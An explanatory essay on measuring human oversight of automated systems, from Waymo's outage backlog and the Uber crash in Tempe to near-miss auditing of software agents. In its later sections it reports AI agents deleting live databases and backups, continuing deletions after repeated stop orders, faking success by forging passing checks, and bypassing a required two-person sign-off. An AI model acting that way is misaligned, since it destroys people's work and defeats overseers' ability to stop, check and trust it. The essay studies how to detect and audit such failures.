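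Queueing may explain why conditions worsened so quickly after five fairly good hours. Suppose remote staff can answer 140 requests a minute. If 130 arrive each minute, few cars wait long. If 150 arrive, the backlog grows by ten every minute, and after an hour a new request joins a line of 600 and waits more than four minutes. Before Waymo explained the stoppages, the law professor Bryant Walker Smith suggested in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that poor management of such a queue could make delays spiral. He also noticed that some robotaxis were blocking others, which would presumably generate more requests.

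Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that the outage also knocked out cellular networks, so some cars may have lost contact with staff altogether instead of just getting slow answers. Waymo's account mentions only the backlog. Koopman told Fortune (2025) that the stoppages looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software.

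Neither Waymo's answer to the regulator nor the city's comments on the outage mention a crash. That is reassuring about how the cars behave while they wait, but it is weak evidence about their crash rate. At the fleet's average pace in the first half of 2026, 829 cars would cover about 70,000 miles in 11 hours. Waymo's usual rate is roughly 0.7 injury crashes per million miles, or about 0.05 over that distance. Even if the outage had made injury crashes ten times as likely, the chance of having none would have been about 60 percent.

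*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), also filed on behalf of the city's emergency services, lists 42 incidents involving automated vehicles between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. A stopped Waymo delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes. Another blocked the way to the substation where the outage began, and firefighters had to move it before more units could get in. One city transit vehicle was delayed by 41 minutes.

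City workers did some of the work that Waymo's staff couldn't keep up with. On a day with about 40 percent more 911 calls than average, dispatchers called Waymo's emergency-crew hotline 31 times and spent more than two and a half hours on those calls, mostly on hold. Incident reports peaked between 6 and 8 p.m., after Waymo had suspended rides, because the suspension didn't clear the cars off the street. At a later city hearing covered by SFCTA, the county transportation authority, Waymo agreed with officials that there was too much reliance on first responders to remove disabled cars.

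### When stopping is a safe way to fail

The outage also supports Waymo's side of the argument. The cars that needed an answer waited for one instead of guessing, so the loss of help mostly caused delays. Engineers call this failing safely, and it means heavy dependence on remote staff need not cause crashes when the staff fall behind.

But a stopped car's safety depends on where it stops. Smith distinguishes between a car that keeps moving safely or reaches a safe state while it waits for help and one that pauses in an active lane in a way a human driver would not. He says the second arguably doesn't belong in Level 4, the industry's category for cars that, within set conditions, don't need a human to take over.

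A robotaxi can't always stop and wait safely, especially on fast roads. In early April 2026, the Chinese robotaxi service Apollo Go appeared to shut down suddenly in Wuhan, and its cars stopped all over the city, including on freeways. Understanding AI reports that several crashes seemed to result. The Chinese government doesn't publish crash data, so outsiders can't say how many there were.

Waymo has since added an alert for sudden increases in requests about dark signals, and a way to mark an area as blacked out so that cars there ask fewer questions. The second change reduces the overload by removing some of the checks. Its effect on safety depends on how often remote staff had been preventing something dangerous, which Waymo hasn't published. If the cars had asked about all 7,000 dark signals, and staff would have prevented a dangerous crossing once in 10,000 requests, dropping the questions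 would lead to fewer than one such crossing on average. At a rate of one in 100, it would lead to about 70.

An operator can also prepare for a peak by adding staff, or by taking cars off the road so that each remaining car gets more attention. Waymo tracked a storm in November 2026 and reduced its fleet before it arrived, then paused service at around 11 a.m., according to The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026*. Campbell (2026), in *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*, reports that several cars still caused traffic jams on flooded streets.

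Preparation had worked less well that summer, when dozens of Waymos got stuck in traffic after the July 4 fireworks in San Francisco's Presidio, even though the crowd leaving a fireworks show is highly predictable. Some ran out of power and had to be towed, though ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026) reports no injuries. A storm, a power cut and a traffic jam are too different to compare fairly, but the company can clearly plan ahead and doesn't yet do so reliably.

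### The Uber test car in Tempe

On the evening of March 18, 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself, with an operator in the driver's seat to take over in an emergency. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the last few seconds:

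| Seconds before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| 6 | The operator looks down toward a phone. |
| 5.6 | The system detects the pedestrian but classifies her as a vehicle. |
| 5.2 to 1.5 | The classification keeps changing between vehicle, bicycle and unknown object. Each change discards the record of her movement. |
| 1.2 | The system recognizes an emergency and holds off braking for one second. |
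| 1 | The operator looks up. |
| 0.2 | An alarm sounds as the system plans a gradual slowdown. |
| 0.02 | The operator begins to steer. |

Uber added the one-second delay because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently for no reason. The delay also gave the operator time to take over, but no alert sounded when it began, so the design depended on an operator who was already watching the road. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had enough time to avoid the crash or reduce the impact.

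This operator had been streaming a television show and looked down for 34 percent of the 31.5 minutes that the car was moving on public roads. The longest look lasted 26.5 seconds and passed without incident on the same stretch of road, about 23 minutes before the crash.

The NTSB describes the distraction as a typical effect of automation complacency, the tendency to monitor a system less carefully when it usually works. Uber's fleet had driven that route about 50,000 times, and this operator had completed it 73 times in automated mode. Uber had also cut the number of operators in each test car from two to one less than five months before the crash, according to Fortune (2019). The NTSB found that this gave the remaining operator more to do and left nobody to notice when that person stopped watching.

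Little in Uber's earlier record pointed to the danger. From September 2016 to March 2018, its cars had 37 other crashes and incidents while driving themselves. In 33 of them, another vehicle hit the Uber. The Uber was the striking vehicle in only two, one of them after the operator had taken over and steered into a parked car to avoid oncoming traffic. Yet the software could not anticipate that a pedestrian might cross away from a crosswalk. Operators told investigators that they occasionally met such pedestrians, and their training covered the situation, so they had probably been making up for this weakness.

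The Uber crash shows that supervision can deteriorate without affecting the safety record until someone dies. Uber could have found out earlier, because a camera filmed its operators, but the company rarely checked the recordings. A single death isn't enough to establish how often operators catch errors, or that a second operator would have prevented the crash.

The investigation also identified a safeguard that doesn't depend on human attention. The Volvo that Uber had modified came with its own emergency braking, which switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. Volvo simulated 20 variations of the pedestrian's movements, assuming ideal sensors. Its system avoided the collision in 17 and slowed the car to less than 10 mph in the other three. When Uber resumed testing, it kept Volvo's braking on, put a second operator back in the car and monitored the operators' attention in real time.

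An inattentive supervisor can be worse than none. The May Mobility driver who fell asleep in Atlanta failed to act as a backup, and the driver's hand on the wheel disabled the self-driving system. Understanding AI notes that the driver went to the hospital after the crash.

### A wrong answer about a school bus

Remote workers can also turn a correct decision into a dangerous one. On the morning of January 12, 2026, an empty Waymo in Austin, Texas, came upon a school bus that was picking up students with its red lights flashing and two stop arms out. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives a preliminary account based on video.

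The Waymo stopped for the school bus, as Texas law requires, and was the first vehicle to do so. It then sent remote staff the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" While it waited for an answer, four human drivers passed the bus. An agent in Michigan answered "No", and the Waymo drove on while the stop arms were still extended. The car behind it followed, so six vehicles passed the bus in all, without a crash.

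The formula h = e(1 − c) leaves out errors that people add, and these could matter in a large fleet. If cars request help 10,000 times while safely stopped, and staff wrongly tell them to proceed once in every 1,000 requests, the staff create ten dangerous errors that the software alone would not have made. A company that measured only how many errors its staff caught would miss these ten.

The investigation is still open, and the NTSB hasn't said why the agent got it wrong. The agent may have been overloaded, had a poor view of the bus, or simply been careless. The software had also made mistakes around school buses. The Star's *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents* (2026) reports that Texas officials had counted at least 19 illegal passes between the start of the school year and a December recall, which updated the software in 3,067 cars. In the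 January 12 case, the car stopped correctly but drove on because of the agent's wrong answer. Audacy reports that another Waymo passed a stopped bus on March 25 and that the NTSB has added the incident to its investigation.

### Ford brings back its engineers

Ford's experience is closer to a withdrawal test in reverse, because the company had relied on automated checks and then added people. TTNews' *Ford Has Been Rehiring Quality Inspectors as AI Falls Short* quotes Ford's chief operating officer, Kumar Galhotra, as saying that the company had been "relying more and more on automated quality systems" without getting the results it wanted. In June 2026, Ford said it had hired 350 veteran engineers, some of them former employees. The same week, it ranked first among mainstream brands in JD Power's survey of problems with new cars, up from tenth a year earlier.

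Ford hired the 350 engineers over three years, which makes it harder to conclude from the timing that engineers had been preventing defects all along and that the AI could not. Ford (2026) gives the number hired as "roughly 300". Ford also kept its AI, and Rogelberg (2026), in *Ford on why it hired 350 ‘gray beard’ engineers*, reports that one vision system now has more than 1,000 cameras in 33 plants. The engineers review designs before they reach the factory and have reprogrammed some of the AI tools, so they probably reduced the number of errors as well as catching more of them.

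Other changes may also have contributed to Ford's improvement. Its reported problems fell by 41 per 100 vehicles, to 152, but JD Power (2026) found that the industry average also fell by 17, from 192 to 175. The industry-wide trend could account for about two fifths of Ford's gain. Ford also credits working more closely with suppliers, testing software much more heavily and replacing about two thirds of its senior leaders in engineering, supply chain and manufacturing.

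The survey is also an odd measure of dangerous errors. It covers the first 90 days of ownership, and better cupholders contributed more than anything else to the industry's improvement this year. Ford remains the most recalled automaker in America, though Galhotra expects recalls to fall as newer vehicles replace older ones.

The remaining evidence is the testimony of Ford's executives that automation alone had disappointed them. They had little reason to invent something so embarrassing, so their testimony deserves some weight, but it doesn't include an estimate of how many defects the engineers caught. Comparing models that got the extra reviews at different times would be much more informative.

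A smaller case at Commonwealth Bank of Australia is easier to interpret. *The Work AI Handed Back* (Illingworth, 2026) recounts that the bank cut 45 customer service jobs in 2025, saying that an AI voice bot had reduced calls by 2,000 a week. Meanwhile, it was offering staff overtime and putting team leaders on the phones. The bank reversed the cuts and admitted that its assessment had been flawed. The overtime showed that the bank still needed people to handle calls, and checking it before the cuts might have prevented the mistake.

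### How much reviewers catch

Accidents and reorganizations rarely reveal what share of errors people catch, because nobody knows how many errors there were. Researchers can measure this share in an experiment by giving reviewers material with known errors and counting how many the reviewers miss.

Clinicians increasingly approve text that software has drafted. *For the record*, a review of voice technology in dentistry and wider healthcare, cites a study in which human review reduced clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6 percent to 7.8 percent. If those are shares of notes with at least one such error, review fixed about 88 percent of the faulty notes.

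This is a respectable result, but more than half of the notes contained errors, which gave the reviewers good reason to read carefully. They may do worse with a system that makes errors in one note in 100. The review adds that omissions may be especially hard to catch, because the reader has to notice that something is missing.

In one simulation, clinicians took an average of 4.5 minutes to edit each draft. At that rate, a doctor with 20 patients a day would spend an hour and a half editing, and a busy doctor would be tempted to skim.

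*A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found 35 studies of AI-drafted replies to patients' messages, published between 2023 and 2025. In real-world pilots, clinicians needed to edit nearly all of the drafts they used. However, the studies commonly measured how much text clinicians changed, which doesn't show whether they caught the errors. A clinician can rewrite the greeting, shorten two paragraphs and leave the wrong dose in the third. Only a test using drafts with known errors would show how often clinicians catch them.

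### When better software makes people less careful

Experiments on visual search, including ones modeled on airport baggage screening, have found that people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. After looking at hundreds of harmless bags, people tend to stop searching each one sooner and to need stronger evidence before calling something a weapon. Reading invoices or computer code is a different task, so the effect may differ in size, but there is no obvious reason why it wouldn't occur in people reviewing an AI system's work.

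Better software can fail to reduce harm if its reviewers become less attentive. Suppose a software agent makes 1,000 dangerous errors per million tasks and its reviewers miss 1 percent of them, so 10 cause harm. An update cuts the errors to 100 per million tasks. The reviewers now see so few errors that they start to miss 10 percent of them, so 10 still cause harm.

The reviewers' manager would have trouble noticing, because the drop in corrections from 990 to 90 per million tasks would look like a great success. It might seem to justify cutting the number of reviewers.

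In general, harm falls only if the share of errors that people miss grows by a smaller factor than the errors shrink. The table gives harms per million tasks under three assumptions about what happens each time the software makes ten times fewer errors:

| Dangerous errors per million tasks | Reviewers keep missing 1% | Missed share roughly triples each time | Missed share rises tenfold each time, up to 100% |
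|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 100 | 1 | 3.2 | 10 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 1 | 10 |
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.3 | 1 |

The last column is a pessimistic assumption, and none of the clinical studies measured anything like it. The middle column may be more realistic. In that column, the software still makes people safer, but each tenfold improvement reduces harm only about threefold.

Even in the last column, the cancellation has a limit. Once the agent makes fewer than 10 dangerous errors per million tasks, it causes less harm than at the start even if the reviewers miss every error. The riskier stage is before that, when the software is good enough that people stop watching closely but still makes enough errors that they need to watch. Uber's test cars were probably at that stage in 2018.

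## Whether the road methods work for software agents

Road researchers judge danger by how close an encounter came to a crash and what somebody had to do to avoid it. A software agent can also come close to causing harm, for example by preparing a wrong payment, deleting a file that still has a backup, or writing a security hole that a colleague removes before release. Much of the road vocabulary applies to such cases, although some of it fits badly.

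### Translating the road terms

The idea of a conflict carries over most easily. For an agent, it is an action that would cause harm if nobody stepped in. The other terms follow from that one:

| On the road | For a software agent | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Conflict | An action that would cause harm if nobody stepped in | Somebody has to decide what counts as harm |
| Time to collision | The time, or number of steps, left before nobody can undo the action | Some actions are final as soon as they happen |
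| Required deceleration | The time people need to stop the harm, divided by the time left | It depends on the tools the company gives its staff |
| Evasive action | Refusing an approval, interrupting the agent, editing its output, rolling back a change or quietly repairing it | Many repairs look like ordinary work |
| Delta-V | The loss if the action goes through | Money, privacy and health have no common unit |

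The deadline for catching a software agent's error is less definite than the moment of a collision. A company that pays customers by mistake can ask for the money back, and some will return it. It can restore an overwritten file from last night's backup, but it loses a day's work. An auditor could set the deadline at the point where undoing the action would cost more than a fixed amount. The auditor would have to publish that amount, for the same reason that a robotaxi company would have to publish its threshold for a conflict.

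### A wrong refund batch

An online shop might use a software agent to refund customers whose parcels arrive late. One day the agent works from an outdated list and prepares 300 refunds of $80 each for customers who have already been refunded. The payment system sends out refunds at 5 p.m. At 4:20, a clerk answering one of those customers notices the duplicate and looks at the rest of the batch.

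| Time | What happens | Minutes left | Road counterpart |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1:00 p.m. | The agent submits the batch | 240 | The conflict begins |
| 4:20 p.m. | The clerk notices and starts to act | 40 | Time to accident |
| 4:25 p.m. | The clerk cancels the batch | 35 | Lowest time to collision |
| 5:00 p.m. | The payment run goes out without it | 0 | The moment of the avoided crash |

The shop's safety record lists no incident because no money left the account. A log of near misses should record 40 minutes rather than 35, because the 35 partly reflects how quickly the clerk worked.

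Forty minutes is enough if the clerk can cancel the whole batch with one click. But if the clerk has to cancel the 300 refunds one at a time, at 20 seconds each, the job takes 100 minutes. By 5 p.m. the clerk has stopped 120 refunds and the other 180 go out, at a cost of $14,400. The time needed is 2.5 times the time left, so one clerk can't prevent all of the harm, just as a driver can't avoid a crash if that would require braking harder than the tires allow. Three clerks could cancel all the refunds in time. The ratio of time needed to time left seems a better measure of severity than the minutes alone, and the shop could lower it by adding a "cancel all" button, without changing the agent.

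The full loss would have been $24,000, or $12,000 if half the customers returned the money. The second figure resembles Extended Delta-V, the road measure that subtracts the speed a vehicle could still lose through emergency braking.

To find out whether the clerk prevented the loss, an auditor can replay the afternoon without the clerk. Perhaps the agent compares its refunds with the shop's accounts at 4:45 and sometimes withdraws duplicates itself. The auditor restores the shop's data to its state at 4:20, in a copy that can't send real money, and runs the agent 100 times. If the agent withdraws the batch in 70 of those runs, the clerk prevented a loss that had a 30 percent chance of happening, worth $7,200 on average. Road researchers can only simulate what would have happened, but the auditor can run the actual software.

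The replay is less informative about the clerk, because nobody has a good model of how clerks notice mistakes. This clerk noticed only because a customer happened to write in. If a customer writes in on one afternoon in three, nobody steps in on the other two-thirds, and the agent fails to withdraw the batch on 30 percent of those. The shop would therefore still lose money on about a fifth of the days when the agent made this mistake.

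### When there is no time to react

The refund batch waited four hours for its deadline, but many actions by agents take effect at once. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) examines 695 publicly documented failures involving people and AI agents, a term it defines broadly enough to include chatbots. In one, a coding agent deleted a company's live database and its backups in roughly nine seconds. A person watching the screen might have understood what was happening but could hardly have stopped it.

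Other cases in the collection show evasive actions that failed. A user repeatedly told an agent to stop mass-deleting a Gmail inbox, but it continued. Another agent was clearing one project's temporary files when it deleted an entire section of a disk with a command that bypasses the recycle bin, and attempts to recover the files mostly failed. These cases are closer to crashes in which the driver braked too late than to near misses.

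Wang and colleagues argue that what people can see, stop and undo depends on how a company sets up the agent as well as on the underlying model. If a user must approve every command, the agent can't delete a database until the user answers, however long that takes. With approval switched off, the user has nine seconds to stop the same mistake. Changing this setting will therefore change a company's near-miss figures even if the agent's error rate stays the same, so anyone comparing two periods needs to know the setting in each.

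### How often people step in

The best-known figures on intervention come from Anthropic's February 2026 study of how people use its coding agent, Claude Code. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that new users let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20 percent of sessions, while people who had used it for roughly 750 sessions did so in over 40 percent. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 percent of work steps compared with 5 percent for new users.

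Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy in which experienced users stop checking each action but step in when something looks unusual, according to Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code*. That is plausible and would be a sensible way to supervise. But a user who approves each action can refuse a bad one, and so has less need to interrupt. The added interruptions may therefore be replacing refusals, which aren't included in the interruption rate, without people catching any more mistakes than before.

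There are other reasons for caution. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (The Greek Courier, 2026, a repost of Anthropic's text) acknowledges that some of the rise in automatic approval may just be people adjusting a setting to suit themselves, since the agent asks for approval of each action by default. People who found the agent unreliable are also less likely to reach 750 sessions. An interruption can mean that the user spotted a dangerous command, remembered a missing detail or changed their mind about the task.

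Google's figures show how much two measures of human involvement can differ. The company said in 2026 that AI generated 75 percent of its new code, up from 25 percent in October 2024, and that human developers then reviewed it (The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written by AI*). In October 2026, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) concluded that AI was automating some parts of AI research but humans remained involved. The figure behind that conclusion, given in Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026), is that about 88 percent of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute.

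So AI can write most of the code while people take part in most of the changes. Neither figure measures the share of the AI's errors that people catch. Steering includes telling the agent what to build, which prevents some mistakes but is also a normal part of delegating work. Someone may still have reviewed a change that needed no steering.

Counts of rewritten code come a little closer. *On the Use of Agentic Coding* (Watanabe, Li and colleagues, 2025) examined 567 changes that developers had made with Claude Code and submitted to open-source projects. Maintainers accepted 84 percent of them, and 55 percent of the accepted changes went in without modification, so about 46 percent of all submissions went in unchanged. The revisions included bug fixes, but also documentation and adjustments to a project's own style, so the share of changes that people revised is far higher than the share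 in which they prevented harm. The count also leaves out anything that people rewrote after accepting the change.

### What a falling intervention rate can mean

If people step in less often over time, the agent may have improved or they may have stopped paying attention. The number of interventions doesn't show which happened, because the rate of caught errors, ec, falls when either the error rate e or the catch rate c falls.

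For example, an agent makes 100 dangerous errors per 10,000 tasks and its users catch 90 of them. A year later they catch only 45. Several very different changes would produce that drop:

| What changed | Dangerous errors per 10,000 tasks | Share caught | Interventions | Harms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 100 | 90% | 90 | 10 |
| A better agent | 50 | 90% | 45 | 5 |
| Less attentive users | 100 | 45% | 45 | 55 |
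| Some of each | 75 | 60% | 45 | 30 |

Harm either halves or rises more than fivefold, but a manager would see the same chart of interventions in both cases. The manager could tell them apart by counting harms, but only after those harms had been discovered.

It is reasonable to expect inattention. *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting* (Kasneci and Kasneci, 2026) uses the term "calibration debt" for a growing gap between how much people rely on a system and how much independent evidence would justify. The paper argues that every routine success encourages a little more reliance, while serious failures are too rare to correct it. It presents no new data, but its argument fits what happened to the Uber operator in Tempe, who had completed the same route 73 times in automated mode.

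The mix of tasks can also change, and agents are better at some tasks than others. Some of the clearest evidence of this comes from OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), which measures how coding agents speed up the company's own research. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that without human help, these agents completed 46 percent of research tasks lasting two to four hours. They completed 79 percent of checks on training runs but failed 75 percent of complex coding tasks involving inference, the process of running a trained model.

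At those rates, a team that split its work equally between training-run checks and inference code would have to help with 48 percent of tasks. If it moved to four checks for every coding task, the intervention rate would fall by a third, to 32 percent, even though neither the agent nor its users had changed. Users who learn what an agent is bad at will tend to make this shift on their own, as the users of the scheduling agent Leo did.

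### Successful runs that contain mistakes

Researchers can learn about an agent's underlying errors by reading everything it did, including in runs that succeeded. Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, did this for 2,518 runs on standard tests. The runs covered command-line tasks (1,851), fixing real software (565) and analyzing biological data (102). Most of the agents used models from 2025, such as GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, so the exact rates are probably out of date.

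Two annotators independently looked for the first mistake in each run. They agreed fairly well, and a third settled disagreements. A step counted as a mistake only if it was a decision that changed something, was wrong given what the agent could have known at the time, and led away from a solution.

They found a first mistake in 1,122 runs, and 343 of those runs still solved the task, so counting only final results would have missed the mistakes in them. These 343 runs were 14 percent of all runs but about 30 percent of the successful ones. In software engineering, 44 percent of successful runs contained a mistake.

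Nobody was watching these runs, so no person could correct the agents' mistakes. In software engineering, a failing test or an error message often exposed the mistake, and a passing test confirmed the fix. After a first mistake, agents still solved 72 percent of the software engineering tasks but only 19 percent of the command-line tasks, which gave them less useful feedback. Automatic tests can therefore compensate for an agent's errors much as people do, and the agent loses that help if it moves to work without them.

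An agent's record in software is a seriously limited guide to how it will do elsewhere. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, calls software engineering "somewhat the exception rather than the rule" because programs can check the output and errors surface quickly. It points out that in law, a qualified practitioner has to judge the result.

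Rahman and colleagues found that agents did almost no better when they noticed their first mistake than when they didn't. In software engineering, agents solved 76 percent of tasks either way. At the command line, they solved 18 percent when they noticed and 16 percent when they didn't. The researchers regard this result as tentative because it rests on smaller samples than their main findings. Still, it suggests that an auditor shouldn't count an agent's written admission of a mistake as an evasive action, and should check whether the agent then fixed it.

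The data also allow a rough estimate of how much time an observer would have had to intervene. In the failed runs that Rahman and colleagues selected for their benchmark, the first mistake came on average about 10 steps before the end in software engineering tasks and 22 in command-line tasks. That is often enough for someone watching to intervene. But 84 percent of failed runs in these two areas ended on a step that looked correct, so a person who checked only the last step would usually have had no warning.

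Some mistakes prompt no corrective steps. The researchers' main AI judge identified 65 unsafe actions across the runs, mostly overwriting files, deleting data and destroying databases. None was necessary for the task, and 75 percent were irreversible. In one run that still counted as a success, an agent ran out of disk space and cleared the largest directory it could find, which held the only copy of an experiment that had taken weeks.

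Two AI judges disagreed about how many of the roughly 1,150 successful runs included an irreversible, destructive action. One counted 3 and the other 14, or about one run in 380 versus one in 80. That is a wide range for a figure an audit might depend on.

### The right result without the required check

Some agents went further and faked success. Rahman and colleagues describe agents that wrote placeholder solutions, simulated a finished run or forged a passing check, most often in open-ended tasks where no automatic test could detect the faking.

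The definition of a conflict does not cover every shortcut of this kind. For example, an agent might be required to get a second person's approval before paying any invoice over $10,000, but pay a correct $12,000 invoice without asking. Nobody loses anything, and nobody would have lost anything if no one had intervened, so there was no conflict. But the next invoice may be wrong, and the agent has shown that the approval step won't reliably stop it from paying.

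General Motors' observers counted traffic violations as well as conflicts, and an auditor of software agents should also keep a separate count of skipped checks. Wang and colleagues describe a case in which Amazon's coding agent Kiro, working on a bug with an engineer's elevated access, bypassed the two-person sign-off for changes to live systems and took a cloud service in mainland China offline for about 13 hours. If Kiro had bypassed the same sign-off earlier with a harmless change, that warning would have appeared in a count of skipped checks but not in a count of near misses.

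### Reporting failures that did no harm

In aviation and medicine, staff can report close calls as well as accidents. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) proposes bringing that kind of investigation to software agents. It uses the OECD's distinction between an incident, in which an AI system leads to harm, and a hazard, which could plausibly have led to it. The framework applies to both, so it would cover the refund batch.

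They sort causes into three groups, which the refund case illustrates:

- System factors are choices made in developing the agent, such as leaving out a step that compares each new refund with past ones.
- Contextual factors come from the task, the tools and the information available. Here, the shop had left an outdated list where the agent could find it.
- Cognitive errors are failures in how the agent processed what it had, such as overlooking the date on the list.

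Each group probably needs a different repair, and different companies may have to make them. The shop can delete the old list, but only the agent's developer can change how the model handles dates.

To tell the causes apart, investigators need logs of what the agent did, documentation of the system, access to the system, and information about the agent's tools. Ezell and colleagues recommend that developers and the companies using agents keep this material and provide it on request. Public incident databases rarely have it, because they rely on voluntary reports and published sources. A 2025 draft of the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI called for companies to report the chain of events behind an incident and analyze its root cause, but the EU had not explained how to do the analysis.

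Public databases are also a poor place to look for near misses. Wang and colleagues started from two of them and screened 950 records. They excluded 52 because the agent had not caused an actual failure or harm. Excluding them was reasonable for a study of failures, but an auditor would want to see those 52. They would still be a tiny and unrepresentative sample, since a clerk who cancels a refund batch has no reason to tell a journalist. Records of most near misses can only come from the companies that use the agents.

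### Forecasting rare behavior from a small sample

Road researchers use extreme value theory to forecast crashes from the closest encounters, and a similar method exists for language models. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) tried to predict what a model would do across a huge number of requests by testing it on far fewer. A developer may find no problems in a few thousand prompts, then release the model to people who send it billions.

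A language model usually gives varied answers to the same prompt, so each prompt has some probability of producing a given harmful behavior. That probability can be far too small for the behavior to appear in a handful of trials. For a specific piece of text, researchers can calculate it from the probabilities the model assigns to each successive word or part of a word. For a broader kind of behavior, they can estimate it by sampling many answers. Either way, they can measure how close a prompt comes to causing harm, even if it has never caused any.

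The method then works as follows:

1. Estimate p for every prompt in the sample.
2. Convert it to a score, −ln(−ln p), which rises as p does.
3. Look at the prompts with the highest scores, and fit a straight line to the logarithm of the share of prompts that exceed each score.
4. Extend the line to find the highest score likely to occur among many more prompts.

If the line is straight, the highest score rises by the same amount each time the number of prompts grows tenfold. That means −ln p for the worst prompt shrinks by the same factor each time. An invented example shows how quickly this can add up. In both columns, the worst of 100 prompts produces the behavior once in a million attempts, but the worst of 1,000 differs:

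| Number of prompts | Worst prompt, first model | Worst prompt, second model |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 50,000 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 460 | 1 in 4,800 |
| 100,000 | 1 in 60 | 1 in 760 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 15 | 1 in 180 |

For the first model, −ln p falls from 13.8 to 9.2, which is two thirds of its earlier value. Applying that factor three more times gives 2.7, or a probability of about 1 in 15. Neither model would be likely to misbehave if tested once on each of 1,000 prompts. Among a million prompts, at least one would trigger the behavior in the first model quite easily.

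A fivefold difference in one measurement makes the two forecasts differ by a factor of 12. A real analysis uses more than two points, which helps, but its forecast still depends on a tail that nobody has observed, as road forecasts do. Jones and colleagues nevertheless made useful predictions for up to a thousand times as many prompts as they had tested. The behaviors they predicted included helping with dangerous chemical synthesis and taking actions to gain power.

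The method has one clear advantage over its road counterpart, which assumes that people will keep reacting as they have. The probability that a model produces a harmful action doesn't depend on how people react, so it is closer to the underlying error rate e.

The forecast holds only if the test prompts resemble the ones the model will receive later. That is harder to ensure for an agent, because its situation at step 50 depends on everything it has already done. An auditor would need realistic half-finished tasks instead of a list of questions. An auditor who knows how likely an agent is to attempt a deletion also still doesn't know whether the files had a backup.

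### Where the comparison with roads breaks down

A one-second margin is equally tight at every intersection, at least for drivers with similar reactions and brakes. For software agents, forty minutes is plenty of time to cancel a payment but far too little to recall 10,000 letters. Dividing the time people need by the time left makes such cases comparable, but somebody has to estimate the time needed, and companies could easily underestimate it. Even on the road, where everyone measures in seconds, the number of near-crashes per crash varied more than a hundredfold between types of conflict in the 100-Car data. There is no reason to expect this ratio to vary less among refunds, deletions and legal drafts, so an auditor should count them separately.

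Harm from software can also take much longer to appear. Wang and colleagues describe a fault that an app-building agent, Lovable, introduced into more than 170 apps. The access-control code let in the people it was supposed to block, and the apps were released before anyone noticed. A crash is obvious, but a fault like this does harm only if an intruder finds it, and the app's owner may never learn of the intrusion. Until someone discovers the harm, the record looks clean and there is no near miss to count.

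Frequent updates make the delay a bigger problem. If a version of an agent stays in use for two months and its harmful errors take an average of six months to surface, only about 15 percent of them will be known by the time the next version arrives. This assumes that errors occur evenly over the two months and are equally likely to surface at any time afterwards. The company would have to decide whether to trust the new version while most of the old one's harms were still hidden.

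Updates also limit how much data a company can collect on each version of an agent. By the rule of three, a company needs about three million tasks without any harm to show that an agent causes less than one harm per million tasks. At 100,000 tasks a week, that takes 30 weeks. If the model changes every eight weeks, the company completes only 800,000 tasks per version and can only rule out rates above 3.75 per million. It could combine data from several versions, as studies of Waymo's crashes effectively do, but this is safe only if the versions behave alike, and a new model may be better overall yet make mistakes that its predecessor never made. Near misses are more useful because a company could collect enough of them in eight weeks to notice a change.

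Some repairs are never logged. Like the hospital nurses who patched problems without telling anyone, office workers can fix an agent's errors without reporting them. A programmer might rewrite an agent's function a week later because it was confusing, and remove a bug without noticing it. An accountant might correct a figure in a spreadsheet that the agent can't see. A road camera would at least record the swerve, but these repairs may leave only an ordinary edit among thousands of others.

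### Complete logs and exact reruns

Software has two advantages over road research. A company can record every command an agent runs and every response it receives, whereas trees and other vehicles can block researchers' view of a vehicle on the road. The company can also restore an earlier state and run the task again, as in the refund case.

Complete logs are useful only if somebody can read them, and no one can read millions of them. AI models can help, but the six that Rahman and colleagues tested were poor at finding mistakes in logs. None located the first mistake in more than a third of the long software engineering and command-line runs. Deciding whether a run contained a mistake was easier. GPT-5.5 flagged 82 percent of the software engineering runs that contained one, but the published figures imply that it also flagged about 55 percent of those that didn't.

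A reviewer with those rates would raise too many false alarms to be practical for finding rare errors. Among 10,000 runs of which 100 contain a mistake, it would raise 82 correct alarms and about 5,400 false ones, so a person would have to examine about 67 flagged runs to find each real mistake. Newer reviewers should do better, and Rahman and colleagues trained a small model that located first mistakes more accurately than much larger models did. The more serious limitation is that a company has to know a reviewer's false-alarm rate on its own ordinary work, where mistakes are much rarer than in a benchmark.

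Searching for dangerous commands is a poor substitute. A simple keyword scan would have missed 77 percent of the 65 unsafe actions, because whether a deletion is harmful depends on what the files were and whether another copy existed.

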